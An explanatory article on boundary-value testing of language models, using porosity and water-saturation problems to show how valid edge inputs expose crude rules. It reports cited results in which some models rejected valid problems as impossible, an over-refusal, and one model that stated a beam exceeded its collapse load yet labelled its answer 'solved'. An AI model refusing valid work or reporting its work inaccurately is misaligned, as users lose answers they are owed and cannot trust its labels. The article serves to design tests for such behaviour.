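# Boundary-value testing of language models with valid but unusual inputs

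## What boundary-value testing is and why suites include valid edge inputs

Boundary-value testing checks software with inputs at the edges of the range it should accept. *Unifying industrial and academic approaches to domain testing* (Kaner and Padmanabhan, 2010) starts with the simplest case, a field that takes whole numbers from 0 to 100. The tester enters 0 and 100, which should work, and then −1 and 101, which should not.

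Testers can do the same with a language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model a problem with a value at the end of the permitted range, such as a rock sample containing no water, and check the reply. The model may compute the answer, comment that the value is odd, ask whether it is a typo, or decline to answer.

Porosity and water saturation, two basic properties of rock samples, are convenient examples because both range from 0 to 1 and can take real values at the ends that few people encounter. Nobody appears to have published a test of language models on either property, so these examples are not evidence of how models behave. Existing tests cover steel beams, spinning disks, sensing protocols, materials problems and science questions with deliberate flaws.

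### Equivalence classes and their edges

A tester first sorts the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members the program should treat alike. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (the ISTQB certifies software testers), give the example of a login name that must have between 6 and 15 characters. The three classes are lengths from 0 to 5, which are too short, lengths from 6 to 15, which are correct, and lengths of 16 or more, which are too long. A program that handles a 9-character name properly will almost certainly handle a 10-character one, so testing both adds little. The tester uses lengths at the ends of the classes: 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16.

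Testing those values catches a very common mistake. Suppose the programmer means to write "if the length is at most 5, the name is too short" but types "less than 5". The program then wrongly accepts names of 5 characters but handles every other length correctly, so a tester who tried 3, 9 and 20 would miss the bug. Hamburg and Roman examine ten wrong comparisons that a programmer might type at this limit. Tests at 5 and 6 catch eight of them, and the other two need a test one step further out.

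The idea goes back to the 1970s, and later accounts often refer to Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook. Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*, a course summary of that book, defines boundary conditions as situations "directly on, above, and beneath the edges" of the classes. An early handbook from the US National Bureau of Standards recommends test data both inside each class and at its boundary, and identifies zero as a value likely to catch errors, as either an input or an output. The technique was popular, but Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) note in *Understanding on the Edge* that it long lacked a precise definition and that practitioners relied on rules of thumb and intuition.

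Much of the vagueness comes from the word "alike". In *Teaching Domain Testing*, Kaner lists several competing meanings (the same result, the same path through the code, the same status in the specification) and chooses a definition based on the error the tester is worried about. Two tests are equivalent relative to a potential error if both could trigger it or neither could. By that definition, porosities of 0.20 and 1.0 are equivalent when the tester is looking for a multiplication error, but not when the concern is that a model treats rare values as impossible.

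### Porosity, water saturation and three kinds of input

Picture a one-litre block of sandstone. It looks solid, but it consists of sand grains pressed together with small gaps between them. If the grains take up 0.8 litres, the gaps take up the remaining 0.2 litres, and the block has a porosity of 0.20:

porosity = volume of pore space ÷ total volume

Now put fluid in the gaps, 0.05 litres of water and 0.15 litres of oil. Water saturation is the share of the pore space, not of the whole block, that holds water:

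water saturation = volume of water ÷ volume of pore space = 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25

Both quantities are a part divided by the whole that contains it, so neither can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Most real values sit well inside that range. Penn State's *Reservoir Rock Properties* models sand grains as equal-sized balls. Balls stacked squarely leave 1 − π/6 of the space empty, or about 0.48, whatever their size, and the tightest stacking leaves 0.26. Rock usually has less empty space because cement and smaller grains fill some of the gaps. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Log Interpretation*, a chapter from the oil-services company Schlumberger, gives porosities of 0.10 to 0.15 for well-consolidated sandstones, 0.30 or more for loose sands, and zero, the bottom of the scale, for a piece of glass.

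An *ordinary input* is a value well inside the allowed range and common in practice, such as a porosity of 0.20. A *valid edge input*, such as the glass, is at or very near an end of the range, so the definition allows it, but people rarely see it. An *impossible input* is a value that the definition or a physical law rules out, such as a porosity of 1.1, which would mean the gaps take up more space than the whole block.

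A water saturation of 0 is easy to mistake for an impossible value because it is rare. According to the Schlumberger chapter, the water saturation of a formation is "seldom, if ever, zero", because capillary forces hold some water on the grains and oil cannot push it out. But if a block of the same rock is dried thoroughly in a laboratory, air fills the pores and the water saturation is 0. A saturation of 1.0 is also on the limit, but it is common, since the rock below an oil accumulation is full of water. It is therefore a poor test of whether a model mistakes unfamiliar inputs for invalid ones.

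Hamburg and Roman use "impossible" in another sense, for inputs so far outside the domain that nobody need specify what the program does with them. Their example is a string of negative length. Nobody can type a login name with −1 characters, so nobody needs to test it. A test suite for a language model, however, should include values such as "a porosity of −0.1", because anyone can type them into a chat window.

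### How a bad rule gets a perfect score

A tester who worries only about nonsense input might write ten problems with impossible porosities: −2, −0.5, −0.1, −0.01, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 20 and 100. (The 20 represents a percentage entered where the problem requires a fraction.) If the model rejects all ten, the tester records a score of 10/10.

Suppose, though, that the model behaves as if it followed a crude rule of rejecting any porosity outside 0.05 to 0.40. The rule accepts typical sandstones and rejects all ten impossible values, but it also rejects many real materials. The Groundwater Project's *Total Porosity* calculates the porosity of loose quartz sand from its density. The dry sand weighs 1.43 grams per cubic centimetre and solid quartz weighs 2.65, so the porosity is 1 − 1.43/2.65, or 0.46, which the rule rejects. It also rejects the clays in the same source's table, at 0.45 to 0.55,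 and the fresh granites, at 0.0001 to 0.03. In laboratory tests, the US Geological Survey (USGS) measured porosities of 0.34 to 0.57 in weathered granite, with an average of 0.45, and 0.014 to 0.097 in 20 samples of shale, so the rule would reject many of those as well.

The same calculation works for more unusual materials. Fresh snow with a density of 0.1 grams per cubic centimetre, made of ice with a density of 0.92, has a porosity of 0.89. Peat with a dry density of 0.1 and solid matter of density about 1.5 has a porosity of 0.93. These densities are round figures for illustration. A sample volume that lies wholly inside an open fracture contains no rock, so its porosity is 1.0.

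Whether a batch of ordinary problems would have caught the rule depends on which ones it included. Ten sandstones and sands between 0.10 and 0.35 would all pass, bringing the tester's score to 20/20, while an ordinary clay at 0.50 would expose the rule. But the tester does not know where the model's cut-offs lie. A wider band of 0.01 to 0.70 would include every loose sediment listed in The Groundwater Project's *Effective Porosity* (2020). Only values close to the ends of the valid range would then expose the rule, such as those for the snow, the peat, the fracture, the glass, or the unfractured crystalline rock that the same table lists as going down to 0.00.

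A model passes a problem when it accepts a valid porosity or rejects an impossible one. Four simple rules would score as follows.

| Porosities the model accepts | Ten impossible inputs | Ten ordinary inputs (0.10 to 0.35) | Four valid edge inputs (0, 0.89, 0.93, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/4 |
| everything | 0/10 | 10/10 | 4/4 |
| 0 up to, but not including, 1 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 3/4 |
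| 0 to 1 inclusive (correct) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/4 |

A model that accepts every input scores perfectly on both kinds of valid input, so only the impossible inputs reveal the problem. The third row shows a familiar programming error, using "less than" where the rule should be "at most". Only one item, the porosity of exactly 1.0, reveals it.

Real models both reject valid problems and accept impossible ones. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. They set each load or speed at a chosen distance below the known limit at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts (a valid problem) or above it (an impossible one). GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, rejected 19 of the 20 beams loaded past collapse. A test with only impossible beams would have missed its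 false alarms on 18 of the 38 valid beams and disks, where it answered "cannot solve" or withheld a required value. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 20 valid beams but rejected none of the impossible ones.

### What changes when the software is a language model

In principle, a form field has a document that specifies what it accepts, though Kaner points out that commercial firms often never write one. A language model has no such document, because nobody has listed the porosities it should accept. The tester has to work out the rule from the definition of the quantity and the wording of the problem, and the wording can be less definite than it looks. Yang and Wang's main problems did not say whether their numbers were exact. If they were rounded, every beam in that set with a load 3% or less past collapse could be possible. A model that accepts such a beam may have missed the violation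 or may have allowed for rounding. Some formulas also break down at 0 or 1 even though the value is valid, and a tester needs to know that before attributing an error to the model.

A language model also has no line of code where somebody could mistype a comparison sign. Such mistakes were the original reason for testing at the edges, so the case for doing it with language models has to rest on how they behave. Some of that behaviour looks like a misplaced boundary. In one series of Yang and Wang's beams, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six beams loaded 0.03% past collapse and all six loaded 0.1% past it. But the same model missed larger violations in other sets, and Yang and Wang decline to call the step a general threshold. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, accepted a beam loaded 30% beyond collapse.

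Equivalence classes work less well for language models. With the login form, one 20-character name could represent every name that is clearly too long. With a model, a correct rejection at 1.1 is decent evidence about 1.1 but weaker evidence about 1.5. Edge tests are still worth including because a model that confuses rare inputs with impossible ones should show it most clearly there, but they are not enough on their own.

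A language model may also answer a problem on one run and reject it on the next, because it usually picks its words partly at random. A conventional range check, by contrast, always returns the same verdict on the same input. A single result at a porosity of 1.0 is only one sample of the model's behavior, so a suite needs to repeat each test.

Testers must also decide what counts as a pass. Even for ordinary software, Kaner and Padmanabhan find "stunningly little guidance" on this. They remind testers that people buy a program for its results, not "to obtain an input filter", so a test should follow the value into whatever the program does with it next. Accepting a valid edge input is therefore not enough to pass. If a model accepts a porosity of 1.0 for a one-litre volume and then reports 0.4 litres of pore space, it has failed. A model can call the value unusual and still pass if it correctly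 gives one litre, and some users would appreciate the remark.

A model's reply can also contradict itself, which a form field cannot easily do. When the beam was loaded 30% past its limit, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still supplied the requested bending moment and marked the problem "solved". A person might catch the warning, but software that reads only the label would pass on the bending moment.

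### Refusing harm and rejecting bad input

Language models also decline requests because the answer could be used to cause harm. We call this a harm refusal. For example, a model may withhold correct instructions for making a poison because of what the reader might do with them. We call it a validity rejection, or simply a rejection, when a model declines a request because no correct answer exists. For example, a model may reject a question about how much pore space there is in a one-litre block with a porosity of 1.1, because no volume of pore space fits that description. Yang and Wang's counts include only validity rejections.

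One way to distinguish dangerous requests from impossible inputs is to ask whether the user's purpose matters. A toxicologist may have a good reason to receive information that a stranger should not, so the right response to a dangerous request can depend on who is asking and why. A porosity of 1.1 is impossible whoever the user is. Over-refusal, which means refusing requests that deserved an answer, can come from misjudging either danger or validity. A model that refuses requests because they contain the word "toxic" needs a different correction from one that treats 0.40 as the upper limit of porosity.

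A single test item can combine a valid edge value with a hazardous topic. For example, a problem might involve a seal for a tank of poisonous gas, made of a material with zero porosity. Zero is a valid edge input here, and a model that declines the problem may be objecting to the zero or to the gas. If the reply gives no reason, the tester cannot tell which. A problem about glass would test the same value without mentioning poisonous gas.

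## Deciding whether an edge input is valid

Before putting a porosity of 1.0 into a test, the tester has to know what a correct reply would be. The tester can usually work this out by checking, in order, whether the definition of the quantity allows the value, whether the formula in the problem gives a result for it, and whether the value fits the situation in the problem. The definition comes before the formula, even though a program can check the formula automatically, because a formula can fail at a valid value and return a plausible number for an impossible one.

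The formulas here come from petrophysics, the study of the physical properties of rocks, and strong models probably know them. Ermilov (2026) tested 72 models on 505 questions in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 504 right. But every question had exactly one correct option out of four, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would challenge a number in the question.

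### What the definition allows

Porosity is a fraction of total volume, so it can be 0 or 1 but not 1.1. These limits follow from the definition alone, whereas calculating the load at which a steel beam collapses requires some mechanics.

A model should answer when asked for the porosity of a litre of water, because the ratio of pore volume to total volume has a value even if water is not a porous material. Petrophysicists use this case. Glover (2009), in *What is the cementation exponent?*, tests an equation by asking what it gives for "a beaker of the saturating fluid", which he treats as the case where porosity approaches 1. He does write "approaches", so a model can reasonably add to its answer that a volume with no grains is not really a rock.

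The tester also has to know which kind of porosity the problem uses. PetroWiki's *Rock density and porosity*, a page from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, distinguishes connected pores from isolated ones. A block of glass foam with sealed bubbles might have a total porosity of 0.90 and a connected porosity of 0, and both figures would be right. Total porosity determines the block's weight, while connected porosity determines whether water can get through it. The tester should therefore write "total porosity" in an item about density.

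Checking each value separately can miss an invalid input, because two values can each be valid and still be impossible together. The fluids in a rock share its pore space, so their saturations must add up to 1. A water saturation of 0.7 and an oil saturation of 0.5 are each ordinary, but they add up to 1.2. Likewise, a rock with a total porosity of 0.20 cannot have a connected porosity of 0.25.

Finally, the definition of porosity applies to the rock, not to the instrument's reading. *Archie's law* (Glover, 2016) describes how commercial laboratories measure porosity by letting helium into a dried core (a cylinder of rock cut from a well), usually with an accuracy of ±0.005. An error of that size could produce a reading of −0.002 for a core with almost no pores. "The core has a porosity of −0.002" is impossible, but "The instrument read −0.002" is valid, and the right reply to it is that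 the porosity is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Bulk density gives an answer for any porosity

The bulk density of a rock is its mass divided by its whole volume, pores included. In his course notes, Glover, in *The Formation Density Log*, writes it as a weighted average of the solid and the fluid. With φ for porosity:

bulk density = (1 − φ) × grain density + φ × fluid density

Quartz grains have a density of 2.65 grams per cubic centimetre and fresh water has a density of 1.0. A quartz sandstone with a porosity of 0.25 and water in its pores has a density of 0.75 × 2.65 + 0.25 × 1.0, or 2.24. The same formula gives exactly the density of solid quartz, 2.65, at a porosity of 0 and exactly the density of water, 1.0, at a porosity of 1.

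With an impossible porosity of 1.1, the grains contribute −0.1 × 2.65 = −0.265 and the water contributes 1.10, so the total is 0.835. That total looks plausible on its own, since Glover's table of common substances lists oil at 0.85. The total stays positive until the porosity passes about 1.6.

Checking the answer against typical rock densities does not help much. Density logs, which engineers record continuously by lowering an instrument down a well, usually run from 1.95 to 2.95, the normal range for rocks. The 0.835 falls outside this range, but so does the correct answer of 1.00 for a porosity of 1. A tester who threw out answers below 1.95 would reject the valid edge input along with the impossible one.

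The same mistake is much easier to spot if the pores contain air. Air's density is close to zero, so a porosity of 1.1 gives a bulk density of −0.265, and density can't be negative. A model might reject this dry problem because of its absurd answer and still accept the wet one, so the wet version is a better test of whether the model checks the porosity itself.

Engineers more often run the formula backwards, to get porosity from a measured density:

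φ = (grain density − bulk density) ÷ (grain density − fluid density)

A valid bulk density can give an impossible porosity if the assumed grain density is wrong. Glover warns that biotite, a heavy mica, can raise the grain density of a sand to 2.84. If such a sand has a porosity of 0.10 and contains fresh water, its bulk density is 2.656. An engineer who assumes quartz grains will calculate a porosity of (2.65 − 2.656) ÷ 1.65, or about −0.004. A good reply would say that porosity cannot be negative and question the assumed grain density.

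### Archie's law at the upper end of porosity

Petroleum engineers use Archie's law to estimate how much of a rock's pore space holds water and, by subtraction, how much holds oil or gas. The law relies on resistivity, a measure of how strongly a material opposes an electric current. Salty water conducts well, and the law treats the grains and the oil as nonconductive.

The Kansas Geological Survey's *PfEFFER Concepts* splits the law into two equations. One gives the resistivity the rock would have if water filled all its pores. The other compares that figure with the resistivity actually observed, and attributes any excess to missing water. The Kansas Geological Survey's *The Archie Equation* combines them:

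water saturation = [(a ÷ φ^m) × (water resistivity ÷ rock resistivity)]^(1/n)

The constant a is often 1, m is around 2 and n is generally 2. With those values, a porosity of 0.2 and a water resistivity of 0.1 ohm-metres, the rock would have a resistivity of 0.1 ÷ 0.2² = 2.5 ohm-metres if it were full of water. The observed resistivity is 10 ohm-metres, four times that. Since n is 2, the water saturation is the square root of one quarter, or 0.5.

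At a porosity of 1 there are no grains, so the water-filled resistivity equals that of the water, 0.1. The observed resistivity is 100 times higher, which gives a saturation of 0.1. The arithmetic is valid, but engineers obtained the exponents by measuring rocks, and a model's answer could reasonably include that caveat. At the impossible porosity of 1.1, the formula gives 0.09, which looks no more unusual than 0.1.

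The formula can also fail in the middle of the range. With a porosity of 0.05 and the same two resistivities, the water-filled rock should have a resistivity of 40, but the stated value is 10. The calculated saturation is therefore 2, although saturation cannot exceed 1. Each input is acceptable by itself, so either one of them is wrong or something other than the pore water is conducting, as some clays do. A model misses this conflict if it reports a saturation of 2 or rounds it down to 1 without comment.

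A formula meant only for the middle of its range can give a finite, ordinary-looking answer at a valid edge that is still wrong. Glover's 2016 paper examines this problem in Archie's law, which relates a rock's resistivity to its porosity. Most engineers let the law's multiplier, a, vary to fit their data, and in Glover's analysis of 3,562 core samples from 11 reservoirs, the best-fitting values ranged from 0.81 to 1.72. At a porosity of 1 there is only water, so the law should return the water's own resistivity, which requires a = 1. With a = 1.72, it returns 0.172 for water whose resistivity is 0.1.

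Glover nevertheless found that letting *a* vary gave a slightly better fit to the measurements. He attributes this to systematic errors in the porosity, salinity and temperature data, which the extra constant happens to offset. A tester can avoid the dispute by setting *a* to 1. If an item sets *a* to 1.72 and the porosity to 1, the formula and the physics give different answers. Both are defensible, and a model that explains the difference deserves credit.

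### Permeability breaks down at 1 and recovers at 1.1

Permeability measures how easily a fluid flows through a material. For a bed of equal spheres of diameter d, a standard estimate is the Kozeny–Carman equation:

permeability = d² × φ³ ÷ [180 × (1 − φ)²]

The 180 is the product of 72, which comes from the geometry, and 2.5, an average value for how much the winding route through the pores adds to the resistance. *Modeling single-phase permeability in uniform grain packs* (2020) gives this breakdown and a warning that the equation is often not valid for consolidated rock or for grains that are far from spherical.

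At a porosity of 0.25, the permeability is about 0.00015d². At 1, the denominator is zero, so the calculation fails and a program may print an error or "infinity". At 1.1, however, 1 − φ is −0.1, which squares to 0.01, and the equation returns (1.331 ÷ 1.8)d², or about 0.74d², without an error.

A second formula for the same quantity shows how much this depends on the algebra. *Permeability of a bubble assembly* (Rouyer, Pitois and colleagues, 2009) compares Kozeny–Carman with an equation based on how fast spheres settle in a liquid, d² × φ^5.5 ÷ [18 × (1 − φ)]. It also reports permeability measurements for beds of tiny bubbles, which agreed well with Kozeny–Carman between porosities of 0.4 and 0.85 when the bubble surfaces behaved like rigid walls. The two formulas give the following values at a few porosities, in units of d².

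| Porosity | Kozeny–Carman | Settling-speed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | division by zero | division by zero |
| 1.1 | 0.74 | −0.94 |

The two formulas agree closely at a porosity of 0.85 but differ tenfold at 0.99, where the spheres are so far apart that neither formula has much experimental support from this study. Both grow without limit as the porosity approaches 1. At the impossible porosity of 1.1, the settling-speed formula gives a negative permeability because, unlike the other formula, it does not square 1 − φ. Whether an impossible input produces a suspicious answer therefore depends on which formula the problem uses, so checking for numerical errors is not a reliable way to decide whether an input is valid.

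Kozeny–Carman correctly gives zero permeability at zero porosity, but it is less reliable just above zero. *Network-inspired versus Kozeny-Carman based permeability-porosity relations applied to Biot's poroelasticity model* (2020) points out that the equation assumes some flow at any porosity above zero. In a real material, the few remaining pores may not form a connected path through it. The paper's network approach gives zero permeability until the porosity exceeds a threshold, which depends on how the pores connect. A porosity of exactly 0 is therefore a cleaner test item than 0.01, for which the two models can give different answers.

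### When division by zero has an answer

Dividing by zero can mean that the answer grows without limit, that no answer exists, or that an answer exists but is better found another way. A tester has to work out which case applies, because each has a different correct reply.

Archie's law, rearranged to give the resistivity of the rock, is an example of unlimited growth. At a porosity of 0.2, with the constants used above, the resistivity is 2.5 ÷ S², where S is the water saturation. A saturation of 1 gives 2.5 ohm-metres, 0.1 gives 250 and 0.01 gives 25,000. At 0 the division fails, but a dry core is a valid object, and the trend makes physical sense because the law assumes that only the water conducts. The model should reply that the calculated resistivity grows without limit as the water disappears. It might add that a real dry rock has a very high but finite resistivity, because the grains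 conduct slightly.

For the Kozeny–Carman equation at a porosity of 1, the model should give a similar reply with a stronger caveat. It should give the limit and say that the problem needs another equation. Fewer grains mean less resistance, so it is reasonable that the predicted permeability grows as porosity approaches 1. But at 1 there are no grains, so there is no grain diameter d to use. In an open fracture, flow depends on the distance between the walls, which is not in the equation.

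Water saturation is undefined at a porosity of 0 because it is the volume of water divided by the volume of pore space, and both are zero. Taking a limit does not give a single value either, because saturation stays at 1 if the pores are full of water as they shrink to nothing, and at 0 if they are dry. An answer of 0 is not justified by the fact that a solid block contains no water, since one could equally call the block fully saturated because it has no empty pores.

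Archie's law is misleading here too. With the two resistivities held at 0.1 and 10, the calculated saturation rises as porosity falls, reaching 1 at a porosity of 0.1 and then increasing towards infinity. Saturation cannot exceed 1, so a model that reports an infinite saturation has applied the formula outside its valid range.

A problem can have a definite answer even when it includes an undefined saturation. *A framework for subsurface monitoring by integrating reservoir simulation with time-lapse seismic* (Van IJsseldijk, Hajibeygi and Wapenaar, 2023) calculates the fluid term in the density of a rock containing two fluids by multiplying each fluid's density by its saturation, adding the results and multiplying the sum by the porosity. When the porosity is 0, this term is also 0. Suppose a problem describes solid quartz with "a porosity of 0 and a water saturation of 0.5" and asks for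 its density. The answer is 2.65 whatever the saturation, and the best reply gives that number and mentions that the saturation has no meaning.

The same paper contains a formula that gives zero divided by zero even though the problem has a definite answer. Gassmann's equation predicts how the fluid in a rock's pores affects its bulk modulus, which is its resistance to compression from all sides. Its inputs include the bulk moduli of the drained rock and of the mineral, which are equal for a solid block. If both are 30 gigapascals and the porosity is 0, the part of the equation that represents the fluid becomes 0 ÷ 0. But a block with no pores contains no fluid, so its bulk modulus is still 30 gigapascals. A model that answers that the problem is undefined is wrong, because only the equation is undefined at these inputs.

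### A formula can have a narrower range than the definition

Formulas for two fluids flowing together bring in another complication. The relative permeability of water is a number from 0 to 1 that says how easily water moves through a rock when another fluid shares the pores. In the widely used Corey formula, the engineer first rescales the water saturation:

effective saturation = (water saturation − residual water) ÷ (1 − residual water − residual oil)

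Residual water is the water that the other fluid cannot push out. The relative permeability is the effective saturation raised to a power, often 4. If the residual water is 0.2 and there is no residual oil, a water saturation of 0.6 gives an effective saturation of 0.5 and, with a power of 4, a relative permeability of 0.0625. At a water saturation of 0.2, the effective saturation and relative permeability are both zero, as they should be, because the remaining water cannot flow.

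A water saturation of 0 gives (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or −0.25, which is +0.0039 when raised to the fourth power. This result is small and positive, as a relative permeability should be, but it is wrong because water cannot flow through a core that contains none. The formula gives the same result for a saturation of 0.4, where water fills two-fifths of the pore space. An exponent of 3 would have given −0.016, which a reader might notice, and an exponent of 3.5 would have given no real number.

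A water saturation of 0 is valid because an oven can remove the residual water. The Corey formula does not apply below the residual saturation, where the correct relative permeability is 0. A model that rejected the problem because "water saturation cannot be lower than the residual value" would raise a false alarm, treating a valid input as invalid. It would confuse the lowest saturation that flow can reach with the lowest possible saturation.

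### Whether the number fits the situation

Once the tester has confirmed that the value fits the definition and knows how the formula behaves, the problem still has to be worded so that it describes a setting in which the value actually occurs.

An oven-dried core is the obvious choice for a water saturation of 0. Glover (2016) describes a routine in which the laboratory cleans the core and then dries it in a humidity-controlled oven, at a temperature low enough to preserve most of the clay structures. Clay can hold some water under these conditions, and people disagree about whether to count it. An item that specifies a clay-free sandstone, dried until its weight stops changing, avoids this disagreement.

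The opposite description, "fully saturated", can be inaccurate in a laboratory. Glover notes that a method that fills a high-porosity sample to 95 per cent might fill a low-porosity one only to 50 per cent. An item that needs a saturation of exactly 1 should state that number as well as the procedure.

A porosity of 1.0 is valid for the space inside an open fracture and for some blocks in a flow simulator, a program that divides an underground region into blocks and assigns properties to each one. A block entirely within a water-filled cave contains only fluid, so its porosity is 1.0, although the program will need a method other than the Kozeny–Carman equation to calculate the flow there.

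Whether a porosity value is sensible depends on the volume it describes. The density instrument in Glover's course notes has a vertical resolution of about 26 centimetres. If a one-centimetre fracture crosses otherwise solid rock, a simple average over that length gives a porosity of about 1 ÷ 26, or 0.04. A porosity of 1.0 is therefore sensible for the space inside the fracture, but not for the density log reading at that depth.

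The definition of porosity allows a value of 1.0, and for that value the density formula gives 1.00 and Archie's law gives a saturation. But "a sandstone core with a porosity of 1.0" contradicts itself, because sandstone is made of sand grains and a porosity of 1.0 means that there are none. A model that answers "1.00 grams per cubic centimetre" has given the density of water. A problem that gives pumice, a rock full of bubbles, a total porosity of 0 contains the same kind of contradiction.

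Testers need to be strict about what counts as a conflict. A sandstone with a porosity of 0.45 would be unusual, but the word "sandstone" doesn't exclude it. If testers mark values as conflicts because they have rarely seen them, they reintroduce the crude rule that edge tests are supposed to expose. Software can include such a rule on purpose. A density-porosity function in pypetrophysics' *Porosity Calculations* has an optional setting that replaces any result above 0.6 with 0.6. That may suit someone who only studies reservoir rocks, but it would be wrong for the space inside a fracture.

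### A porosity of "1.0" may mean 1 per cent

If a sandstone core is listed with a porosity of 1.0, somebody most likely left out a per cent sign. According to PetroWiki, people report porosity either as a fraction or as a percentage, and sometimes use "porosity units", each equal to 1 per cent, to avoid confusion. Glover's course notes plot core porosities on a scale from 0 to 25 per cent, and a well log from the Kansas Geological Survey shows a limestone at about 3 per cent. Someone copying such figures could easily turn 1 per cent into "1.0".

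In a one-litre core, a porosity of 1.0 means 1,000 millilitres of pore space if it is a fraction, but only 10 millilitres if it is a percentage. The bulk density of water-filled quartz rock would be 1.00 g/cm³ in the first case and 2.63 g/cm³ in the second.

Other values in the problem sometimes show whether a porosity of 1 is a percentage or a fraction. If the problem also gives a bulk density of 2.63, the porosity is clearly 1 per cent, and the model can go ahead as long as it states how it read the number. Resistivity values can also help. With a water resistivity of 0.1 ohm-metres and a rock resistivity of 4,000 ohm-metres, a porosity of 1 per cent gives a believable water saturation of 0.5. If the rock resistivity is 10 ohm-metres, the same porosity gives an impossible saturation of 10. Reading the porosity as a fraction gives a saturation of 0.1, but the rock would then be all pore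 space, which contradicts the word "sandstone". In that case, the model should report that neither reading works and ask for the source of the numbers.

If the rest of the problem doesn't settle the question, the model should ask the user. If it has to reply in a single turn, it can give both answers and label them. Choosing one without comment is risky, even though 1 per cent is more likely to be right, because the user cannot see that the model made a choice.

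The missing unit affects impossible inputs too. "A porosity of 1.1" could mean 1.1 per cent, so a model that asks about it, or that states that interpretation and continues, has not necessarily made a mistake. To make the input impossible, the tester must write "a porosity of 1.1, expressed as a fraction". Porosities of −0.1 and 101 are impossible whether read as fractions or percentages.

A water saturation of 1.0 is more likely to be a fraction, meaning the rock is full of water, than a percentage. Rock full of water is common, while a saturation of 1 per cent is rare in the ground. A model can therefore reasonably read "a water saturation of 1.0" as a fraction without asking, unless the surrounding figures are percentages.

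### The correct reply for each case

The table applies the three checks to the cases above. All values are fractions unless otherwise noted. The rocks have quartz grains, and the Archie problems use a = 1, m = n = 2 and a water resistivity of 0.1 ohm-metres.

| Problem | Does the definition allow it? | What the formula returns | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of a water-filled space inside an open fracture, porosity 1.0 | Yes | 1.00 g/cm³ | Compute: 1.00 g/cm³ |
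| Density of a water-filled rock, porosity 1.1 | No | 0.835 g/cm³ | Reject: pores cannot exceed the total volume |
| Density of solid quartz, porosity 0, stated saturation 0.5 | Porosity yes; saturation has no meaning | 2.65 g/cm³ | Compute: 2.65 g/cm³, and mention that the saturation is irrelevant |
| Saturation of a space with no grains, porosity 1.0, resistivity 10 | Yes | 0.1 | Compute: 0.1 |
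| Saturation of a rock, porosity 0.05, resistivity 10 | Inputs yes; result no | 2 | Point out the conflict and ask about the inputs |
| Resistivity of an oven-dried core, saturation 0 | Yes | Division by zero | Give the limit: it grows without bound |
| Kozeny–Carman permeability, porosity 1.0 | Yes | Division by zero | Give the limit, and say that the equation no longer describes the flow |
| Kozeny–Carman permeability, porosity 1.1 | No | 0.74d² | Reject |
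| Relative permeability to water of an oven-dried core, saturation 0, residual water 0.2, exponent 4 | Yes | 0.0039 | Compute: 0, because there is no water to flow |
| Water saturation of a solid block, porosity 0 | Porosity yes; saturation has no value | 0 ÷ 0 | Explain that it is undefined |
| Density of a water-filled sandstone core, porosity "1.0", no unit | Yes, as a fraction or as 1 per cent | 1.00 or 2.63 g/cm³ | Ask which is meant, or give both answers |
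| The same core, with a measured density of 2.63 g/cm³; find its pore volume | Yes | The whole core, or 1 per cent of it | Compute with 1 per cent, and state that reading |

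## Writing the test items and classifying the replies

To turn a valid but unusual value, such as a porosity of 1.0, into a test, the tester needs other values to compare it with, a problem that uses each value, and a way to score replies that range from a bare number to a refusal.

### Choosing the values

*Software Testing* (Jorgensen and DeVries, 2021) uses five values for a quantity with a lower and an upper limit: the minimum, a value just above it, an ordinary value, a value just below the maximum, and the maximum. It adds one value just outside each limit when the test also covers invalid input. For porosity, the seven values could be −0.001, 0, 0.001, 0.200, 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001.

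The ordinary value, 0.200, is the control. If a model cannot calculate the pore space in a block with a porosity of 0.200, its failure at 1.000 is not evidence that it has trouble with boundary values.

A test for a language model also needs values far outside the range, such as −5 and 20. An ordinary range check rejects both 1.001 and 20, but a model might accept 1.001 as a rounding error and reject 20, or read 20 as a percentage and continue.

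Whole numbers have an obvious next value, but for a continuous quantity the tester has to choose the step size, and it is worth choosing several. Yang and Wang placed loads and speeds at signed margins from 0.01% to 30% on either side of the limit. The signed margin is the stated value divided by the limit, minus 1, so with an upper limit of 1, porosities of 1.001 and 1.1 have margins of +0.1% and +10%. At the bottom of the porosity scale, where the limit is 0, the division is undefined, so the tester has to use plain differences, such as 0.001 and 0.1 below zero.

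The limits should come from the values the quantity can take rather than the values people expect to see. Jorgensen and DeVries recall that Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport had to close on June 26, 1992, when the air temperature reached 122°F. Pilots could not make certain settings before take-off because their instruments accepted temperatures only up to 120°F, and a test at 120°F would not have revealed the problem.

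### Counting the tests

Suppose a problem asks how much water a one-litre block contains. The answer depends on two variables:

water volume = total volume × porosity × water saturation

The usual method changes one variable at a time and keeps the other at an ordinary value. Each variable has four other valid values to test, and one more test uses ordinary values throughout. With n variables that makes 4n + 1 tests, or 9 for this problem. Adding the invalid neighbours raises the four values to six, which makes 6n + 1 tests, or 13. Arnicane (2009) derives both counts in *Complexity of Equivalence Class and Boundary Value Testing Methods*. The table lists 12 of the 13 tests. The other is the control, where a porosity of 0.2 and a saturation of 0.5 give 100 ml.

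| Variable changed | −0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 | 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity (saturation stays at 0.5) | Reject | 0 ml | 0.5 ml | 499.5 ml | 500 ml | Reject |
| Saturation (porosity stays at 0.2) | Reject | 0 ml | 0.2 ml | 199.8 ml | 200 ml | Reject |

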